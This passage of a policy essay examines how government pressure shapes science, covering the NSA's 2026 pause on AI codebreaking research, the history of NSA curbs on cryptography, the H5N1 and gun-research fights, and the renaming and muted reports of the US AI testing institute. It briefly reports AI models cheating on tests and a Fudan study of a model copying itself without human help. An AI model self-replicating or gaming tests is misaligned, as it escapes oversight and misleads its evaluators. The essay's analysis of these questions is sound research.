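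Two days later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. A day before the report, VandeHei had thought it unclear whether every company complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about how such work is done and "who sees what when". His remark suggests that the government had asked for something, but doesn't quite confirm it.

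If Anthropic had paused in October, publishing the lattice papers at the end of November was a little surprising. It may have finished them earlier, or the request may not have covered them. The published attacks do not threaten systems in use, while the companies say the withheld ones affect the internet's existing protection. This suggests that the attacks were withheld more because they were dangerous than because they were embarrassing.

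The pause may also affect AI risk research. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what the models can do before release. If they stop testing, they may release a model without knowing how well it breaks codes. The reports do not make clear whether the pause covers these tests or only the search for new attacks.

### The NSA's reasons and its critics

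VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause leaves less to steal and gives banks, hospitals and governments time to change their systems, which takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more engineers than most hospitals, expect to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Switching to a better cipher doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They can store these until they have a way to read them. This is a good reason to warn people early, but also to keep any method of breaking the old cipher secret for longer, because publishing it after everyone has switched would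 still expose the old messages.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of the NSA's case. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes close coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people use. But she distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, the flaws remain, and an adversary may find them first. She also argues that we can't assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other cryptographers have long made the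 same argument.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement, which is probably the closest they came to complaining publicly about the pause.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working on the problem, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this subject.

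A narrower policy would let the research continue inside a secure team and restrict only its release. The New York Times' account suggests that the NSA had something like this in mind for later work. Such a policy would meet much of Goldwasser's objection, but it would leave the NSA with a great deal of control over who takes part. According to Geo News, the agency is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography and to let the NSA see significant findings first. AI companies employ many foreigners, who would need exemptions. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

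The first look raises a different problem because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. A flaw that endangers American banks may also help it read a foreign ministry's messages, so outsiders would have to trust it to have flaws fixed rather than exploit them. In its favour, VandeHei reports that the agency issued a public warning in December, sooner than the companies had expected. But the public can't tell how many flaws it has kept secret.

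Even the warning did harm because it was so vague. Reuters reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically after the announcement. Rumours had also spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Naming the affected systems would have reassured the owners of other systems, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

### The warning letter of 1977

The NSA first confronted academic cryptographers almost fifty years earlier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had published the ideas behind most modern encryption. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded their technique as classified, though it acknowledged they had found it without access to secret material.

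In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes journals and runs conferences, received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer. He warned that papers on cryptography, including some planned for a symposium that October, might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the National Security Agency. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

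The letter affected people anyway. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but warned that if he lost, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you." The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers. They wanted to present anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families, and stood on stage while Hellman spoke. The government took no action.

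Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects he should leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. An agency sometimes can't name a sensitive subject without revealing the secret, which leaves even a cooperative researcher unsure what to avoid.

The government also used legal orders to keep inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. The office did not explain why, say how long the order would last or mention how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government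 withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. Thousands of such orders were in force at the time, so publicity probably mattered as much as the merits of the two cases.

### Grants and voluntary review

Inman next tried to get a law passed to restrict cryptographic research, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's own history. He could then use only money and persuasion to limit the research.

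In 1977 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked to see cryptography proposals submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds academic research. An NSF official agreed but said the NSF would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, and offered to discuss funding the work directly. Adleman protested, fearing his results would be classified. The NSF funded him on the condition that he let the NSF review anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing such material.

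MIT rejected similar wording for Rivest. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so it saw no need for a right to hold them back. The NSF and MIT agreed on different terms, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

Meanwhile a nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered making the review of cryptography papers compulsory. It decided against this, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Instead it proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science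 adviser, and could still ignore the committee's conclusion.

Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He thought basic research was hard to separate from knowledge of actual systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and raised security concerns about two of them. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome, but he doesn't record what the authors changed. The NSA seems to have used its influence sparingly, at least with people willing to submit their work, but the figures don't include authors who stayed away because they expected trouble. The NSA had its own doubts, and worried most that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would reach a journal before anyone could stop it.

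The scheme suited a small field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, published fewer than 100 papers a year. It lasted about a decade. Inman later said that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Davida's fear that the scheme would become compulsory did not come true.

The NSA found other ways to limit the spread of strong encryption, as Corrigan-Gibbs describes. It influenced which projects the military funded, and it had already shaped a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard. IBM proposed a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as IBM's design. In a 1979 speech, Inman called the claim that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". The agency's declassified history shows that this was misleading at best, which is a good reason to be wary of letting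 the agency see new flaws first.

Both men later had regrets. Inman said foreign governments had adopted the new encryption much more slowly than he had feared, and that today he would want to know how soon it could protect companies' secrets. Hellman, whose predictions had largely come true, said he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right.

This history is a better argument for the freedom to do research than for immediate publication. Hellman and his colleagues were mostly designing new encryption methods, which protected people as soon as they used them. The companies in 2026 have found ways to break older security systems that much of the world still relies on.

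### The directive of 1985

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which was meant to settle how the government should control academic research. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the information. The government may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded research unless a statute allows it.

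The directive was meant to make officials decide whether a paper was dangerous enough to classify, under a set of rules and a responsible official, and otherwise let the author publish it. It discouraged the vaguer controls that had worried Hellman and MIT. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the directive was still in force.

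NSDD-189's exception for statutes allows export controls, although the export rules have their own exemption for fundamental research. The directive offers AI companies very little protection because it concerns federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep to themselves. A mathematician with a federal grant at MIT can cite NSDD-189 if an official asks her to hold back an unclassified paper, but she probably couldn't if she did the same work at Anthropic.

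### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams with American funding made versions of it that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

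In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The government relayed the recommendation to them. The board thought that a deliberate or accidental release of the virus could cause a catastrophe, and that most readers did not need the details. Public health experts who needed them would get them privately.

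Nobody could work out how to share the details only with flu researchers who qualified to see them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, then stop hundreds of people from passing the details on. The scientists watching for dangerous mutations in bird flu also worked in many countries, some of which had supplied virus samples and expected to see the results. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by flu specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

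The board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised manuscripts and new information. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, contrary to what many people had believed. The board also concluded that the details would not immediately enable misuse and could help countries spot a dangerous strain. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

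Fouchier had also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April. If the Dutch had refused, the American board's decision would not have been enough for *Science* to publish the paper.

The authors, the journals and the public all knew what the board had asked for and why, so other scientists could challenge the request. Publication was delayed by about six months. But because the request was public, anyone looking for a way to make flu more dangerous also knew that two teams had succeeded.

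### What differs for AI

Hellman, Fouchier and Kawaoka had universities and journals that could take their side. An AI company owns its employees' discoveries, and an employee who thinks the NSA has asked for too much can't send the paper to a journal herself. Hellman thought academics barred from publishing would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". An OpenAI researcher who tried this would probably lose her job after the first talk, and the dismissals of October 2026 will have reminded her of that risk.

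An AI company may not want to resist when the NSA asks it to withhold research. It already has commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors, and the request gives it a more respectable reason. Classification would at least require an official to decide that the information endangered the country. When a company informally agrees not to publish, outsiders can't tell how much of the withheld research the government wanted kept secret.

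Such requests are far more effective when only a few companies do the research. In 1977 the RSA method was already largely public, and thousands of people wrote to MIT for the report on it. In 2026 the NSA reportedly needed to persuade only three companies. If the discovery is dangerous, this is an advantage, because three companies can keep a secret much better than a whole academic field. The advantage lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery, and the NSA has no way to ask a Chinese laboratory to wait.

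Concentration also makes the government's influence hard to see. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He says this is "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the caution. He does not name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA found something frightening or was overcautious.

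Finally, evidence of a risk can show people how to cause it. A virologist who lists the mutations that let a virus spread helps both the people watching for them and anyone trying to make them. Similarly, publishing a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon proves that the safeguards failed, but also shows others how to bypass them.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove a result without revealing the method. To prove that it can break RSA, a company could ask sceptics for a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, then publish those primes. Anyone could multiply them to check the answer without learning how the company found them. But other laboratories would still learn that the problem was solvable and worth their effort. That may be why Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which could show how quickly a capable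 model made them.

Most AI risks can't be proven by publishing a harmless result. If a company says its model would help someone make a pathogen, for example, somebody has to read the model's dangerous answers to check. Government evaluators with security clearances could do this for the public, if politicians let them report their findings freely.

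## What does political hostility do to a science, and is AI risk research affected?

Politicians can drive researchers away from a subject without classifying research or blocking papers. If they attack the work as wasteful or partisan, researchers and their employers may decide that the subject isn't worth the trouble. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than AI, where the attacks began earlier and social scientists have had time to study the effects.

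### Health researchers on a list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Four of the grants paid for studies of sexual behaviour. The amendment failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and the next day a committee employee sent the director's office the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list.

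Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The director reviewed every grant anyway and concluded that all the studies were scientifically sound. Two years later Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers, for about an hour each, and then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come under attack. The 82 who replied reported these changes:

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 who replied | Share of all 162 if nobody else did this |
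|---|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later applications | 51% | 26% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% | 4% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% | 9% |
| Changed career | 5% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows minimums, because it assumes that the 80 people who did not complete the survey changed nothing. Even on that assumption, about one in twelve researchers gave up a study after an attack in which nobody lost any money.

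Reframing could change a study a lot. One researcher switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in married heterosexual couples. Of the four researchers who changed career, two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

About 55% of respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances had fallen. They expected their disguised applications to get through, and NIH officials often recommended disguising them. All but eight respondents had already applied to the NIH again. Much of the research therefore continued under other names.

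About 10% of the researchers said the controversy had made them more determined to finish their research and tell people about it. Some called their place on the list a badge of honour. But these researchers also censored themselves, so a scientist who sounds defiant in an interview may still be removing controversial material from her grant applications.

Kempner's study had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked, and she says it can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. Tenure and seniority did not predict who held back, though 82 people may be too few to show a difference.

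A larger list of this kind appeared in October 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz's staff identified more than 3,400 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that they said promoted diversity policies or Marxist ideas. ProPublica found that the list included a study of mint plants, apparently because the application contained the words "diversify" and "female". Researchers who hear of such cases have good reason to check their wording, even if their subject is harmless.

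### Canadian government scientists

Canada's government restricted what its scientists could say to reporters, rather than what they could study. In November 2007 its environment department began requiring communications staff to coordinate all media interviews, and other departments copied the policy. One geoscientist could not give interviews about a paper in *Nature* on a flood 13,000 years ago. That paper seems unlikely to have embarrassed anyone, which suggests that officials were applying a general rule and not looking for awkward findings.

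In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), had a polling company invite 15,398 members to take an online survey, and 4,069 did. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) gives as its headline figure that 90% of respondents did not feel they could speak freely to the media about their work. But the question was whether they could speak "freely and without constraints", and anyone who needed a press officer's approval would truthfully have answered no.

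In the survey, 37% of respondents said that managers or public relations staff had stopped them, in the previous five years, from answering a question that they had the expertise to answer. That is about 1,500 people, or one in ten of everyone invited, even if it had happened to no one who didn't respond. Some 24% said that people had often or sometimes asked them to exclude or alter technical information in a government document for non-scientific reasons. That figure includes requests from businesses and campaigners, and falls to 19% when only requests from managers and political staff are counted.

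The survey also found that 48% knew of cases in which their department had suppressed or withheld information and so misled people. Hundreds of scientists may have had the same few famous cases in mind, so this figure doesn't show how common suppression was. PIPSC gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. The larger concern is that angry members may have been more likely to reply, and the union had an interest in the result. Most of the scientists (61%) thought the government should usually share findings but with some restrictions, such as for national security.

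According to Global News, the science minister, Greg Rickford, replied that the government had made record investments in science, but this does not address the complaint about interviews.

Justin Trudeau's government took office in 2015 and told its science minister to make sure that scientists could speak freely. When the union PIPSC repeated its survey in 2017 for *Defrosting Public Science*, the share who felt unable to speak freely to the media had fallen from 90% to 53%. This is good evidence that the old policy mattered, but more than half the scientists still felt constrained, which suggests that managers' habits can outlast the government that encouraged them. A later survey, described in The Conversation, found that 92% of environmental researchers in Canada had experienced some kind of interference, including from private industry and universities. That is a broad category, but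 changing the government evidently did not remove the problem.

### Firearm research after 1996

In the early 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for studies of gun injuries. One study linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) campaigned against the programme. In 1996, with the NRA's support, Republican congressman Jay Dickey added a sentence to a spending bill. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the sentence barred the CDC from spending money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took about $2.6 million from the CDC, exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries.

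The Dickey Amendment did not forbid research, but a study showing that guns in the home are dangerous could look like an argument for gun control, and officials could not know in advance which studies Congress would object to. Approving such a study might lose the agency its budget, and refusing it carried no risk, so the CDC mostly stopped funding the subject. In 2011 The New York Times reported that the CDC asked researchers to notify it before they published anything about firearms, and that the agency then told the NRA as a courtesy.

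Gun violence research stayed small for two decades. In a 2017 study, David Stark and Nigam Shah compared research on the leading causes of death in the United States and estimated that gun violence received 1.6% of the federal funding predicted from its death toll. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications fell for about ten years, starting in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

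Clinical, life and social sciences all showed this pattern, which fits two explanations. The CDC's withdrawal may have discouraged researchers it did not fund, which would be a chilling effect in the strict sense, or interest may have waned because gun homicides had fallen sharply since 1993. The amendment also did not end all funding. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, a 2026 paper, notes that the National Institute of Justice kept funding work on criminal justice approaches to firearm injury. Some of the loss was therefore a shift from prevention to policing.

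The recovery of gun violence research suggests that the lack of money did more harm than the Dickey Amendment's vague wording, though the wording gave cautious officials a reason not to look for funding. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Congress still gave the agency no money for it, and little changed at first. Congress later agreed with the clarification and provided funding, and between 2020 and 2022 the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. Researchers who returned to the field found its data scattered and fit only for narrow studies. Dickey came to regret the amendment and called for research in 2012.

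### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Attacks may also change what scientists conclude. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists, whom sceptics have long accused of exaggerating, tended to understate climate change. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". They compared past forecasts by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, with what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.

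They also interviewed scientists about two episodes. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in his interview that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the ones in the IPCC's reports.

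The other episode concerned the West Antarctic ice sheet. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, parts of the ice were changing much faster than the models predicted. The scientists writing the report could have included a rough estimate of how much further acceleration would add to sea level. They left it out, said so, and published a projected rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Several of them told Brysse and colleagues that this was the best judgement possible at the time.

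Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern more to scientists' professional norms than to intimidation. They think scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because their profession values restraint. American politics can't explain the pattern, since the IPCC draws on scientists from around the world. Political attacks do add to the pressure for restraint, however. A scientist who would resist an order to tone down her findings may do so without noticing if it also feels like good scientific practice.

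The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, doubted that the examples showed a fear of drama. He thought they showed a preference for things scientists can calculate over things they can't. He wrote that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions, including some who forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. He had criticised those forecasts because they had no physical basis. He also acknowledged that the theory is hard to disprove, since reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. A fellow scientist replied under the post that such bold forecasters were exceptions, and that people who take bold positions risk ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility.

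Later measurements also weaken the case for a bias towards caution. The IPCC's 1996 report projected a most likely sea-level rise of 8 centimetres over the next three decades, and satellites have recorded 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. In Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, a co-author calls the early projections encouraging. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, and that estimate is where Brysse and colleagues would expect caution to show. An estimate can be right overall because errors in its parts cancel out. A few forecasts, whether good or bad, can't settle whether there is a general bias.

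### Misinformation research from 2023

Misinformation researchers, who study how false and misleading claims spread, faced pressure from Congress, the courts, funders and visa officials within about three years. Their critics accused them of something more serious than waste.

During the 2020 election, Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations ran the Election Integrity Partnership. Its analysts tracked false claims about voting and reported some of the posts to social media companies. By the partnership's count, the companies labelled, removed or otherwise restricted about 35% of the links it sent them. A successor, the Virality Project, tracked claims about Covid vaccines.

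In 2023 a House subcommittee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan demanded documents from several universities and subpoenaed Stanford. That November, its staff concluded that officials had used academics to do what the First Amendment stops the government from doing itself. They published an email in which the head of one partner organisation wrote that the partnership had been set up at the request of the federal cybersecurity agency. The journalist Matt Taibbi published a message in which the Virality Project named true stories about vaccine side effects as a concern for the platforms. Stanford answered that its researchers could not remove anything, that the companies made their own decisions, and that it had never asked them to take down posts about side effects.

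The critics have a good case against the reporting of posts. A university that tells a company which posts break its rules is taking part in moderation, and if officials are involved, people can reasonably ask on whose behalf it is acting. Moderation mistakes also silence people. Facebook removed claims that the Covid virus was man-made until May 2021, when it decided that the question was open. But the companies took no action on about two thirds of the links the partnership reported, so they were hardly obeying orders. These objections also don't apply to studying how rumours spread, which is most of what the field does.

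Two activists sued the researchers in May 2023 with help from America First Legal, a conservative law group. In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hateful posts on the platform. A judge dismissed X's case in March 2024, concluding that its purpose was to punish the group for its speech. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related case against the government, *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' pressure caused their alleged harm, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

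The same month, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down its Internet Observatory, which ran Stanford's part of the partnership. The group's founding director had already stepped down, and the university did not renew the research manager's contract. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue, but it also complained that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling research. Funding and politics probably both mattered, since Stanford had spent millions of dollars on lawyers and a new donor would have had to expect further legal costs. The University of Washington's centre faced similar demands but carried on.

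The Trump administration then adopted the critics' argument. The president signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In April the NSF began to cancel grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation. The agency said it would not fund work to combat misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. This reason applies much better to a project that builds tools for removing posts than to one that surveys what people believe.

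In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told its officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Later that month the department barred five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American companies to censor Americans. One of them, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives legally in the United States. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

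Nobody has counted the studies that misinformation researchers dropped in these years. The field has no equivalent of Kempner's survey.

### The government's AI safety institutes

AI risk researchers have faced a similar accusation of alarmism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt smaller companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

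The effects of politics on AI risk research are easiest to document at government institutes. To judge whether politics has changed their research, it helps to separate the label from the programme. Suppose Mara, the invented researcher, wants to continue her study of chatbots and poor English, and applies to a funder that dislikes the word "fairness". She would change only the label by calling the same experiment a test of reliability with imperfect input, but she would be changing the programme if she stopped comparing groups of users.

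#### New names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. That summer the government expanded its support for technical safety with a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

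In early March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, sent an updated research agreement to the institute's outside partners. Biometric Update reported that NIST told them to remove the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. Wired's milder account said that NIST had dropped those terms from the skills it expected of partners and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The difference matters because ordering scientists to change their goals is a greater intervention than changing the skills a funder asks for.

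Wired reported that the new agreement also left out work on tracing where content comes from and labelling AI-generated material, and no longer encouraged research on discrimination by race, sex, age or wealth. It is uncertain how much research these changes to the programme stopped, because according to FedScoop it had never been clear what the partners' consortium was doing.

In June 2025, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An early draft of the announcement would have called it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and left its responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). NIST (2025) described the renamed center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. According to SSTI, its tasks centred on "demonstrable risks"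 such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, writing for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed this as a continuation of the old mission under a new name.

He was right about the testing of dangerous abilities. The institute later wrote about AI agents that cheat on tests, and it is now asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps someone do something they could not do alone. But it also acquired a job that is hard to reconcile with testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If it finds a serious flaw in an American model, it may give foreign regulators an argument for the regulation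 it has to oppose.

The word "safety" continued to disappear. The international network that the American institute founded in November 2024 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). The members' first joint work under that name was on methods for automated tests, which safety researchers still need. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the American institute's areas of focus as the adoption of AI at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. In May it renamed the consortium to reflect "newly expanded goals" that included innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported.

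#### The pause in public reports

The most important change in 2026 was a reported pause in the institute's public reports on its reviews of AI models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the institute to pause publication while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much to make public. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which Budd, a Republican like the president, raised the reports with two White House officials and asked that publication resume.

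*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, overstated the situation when it reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the institute's output includes a guide to handling incidents during the training and testing of AI, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. It also mentions joint work with the British institute.

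All the models named in the list's 2026 entries are Chinese. The government may be publishing the weaknesses of foreign models and keeping quiet about American ones. An innocent explanation is that anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, whereas American companies let the institute test their unreleased models under voluntary agreements and might stop if it published the results. But in 2024 the institute was able to publish tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models that it had run jointly with Britain.

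#### Who the institute answers to

The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. According to the Associated Press story, the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, was leaving after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

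In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

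Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the institute more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but with the reports paused, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone did.

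#### From AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which orders federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The testing institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* now describes the foundation as a major funder of "SI research". For *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) obtained internal NASA documents and recordings. They show top officials pressing staff to change communications and digital systems faster, and some employees worrying about it. Trump has called people who don't use the term "the enemy", but agencies have applied it unevenly, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal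 agencies*.

This is almost purely a change of label. Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged. But it causes a problem for researchers, who have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. A search of federal grants for that word will now return studies of ordinary chatbots. Anyone counting AI risk grants by keyword will have to treat the months before and after September 2026 separately, much as Kempner could not use the NIH database once researchers had removed controversial words from their titles.

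### Limits on researchers in China

The Chinese government has directly controlled publication on politically sensitive science. In April 2020 CNN found notices on two Chinese universities' websites that required approval from central government officials for papers on the origin of the Covid virus before they were submitted to a journal. The universities later took them down. The notices are good evidence that the state can review research before publication when the subject embarrasses it.

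For AI, the best-documented limits concern contact with foreigners. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. The measures resemble other governments' security controls and don't single out research on risk. But a safety researcher who can't attend a conference misses the informal conversations where people admit what went wrong with their experiments.

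Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but exempt research systems that the public can't use. Chinese scientists have published alarming results about Chinese models. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba had copied itself onto a computer without human help in 90% of trials, compared with 50% for a model by Meta. Censors intent on protecting Chinese industry would have stopped that paper. A Chinese university seems much less likely to publish a study of how well the country's chatbots help the police find dissidents. There is no well-documented case of Chinese officials blocking a paper on AI risk, but a researcher in China would have few safe ways to report one.

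### What carries over to companies

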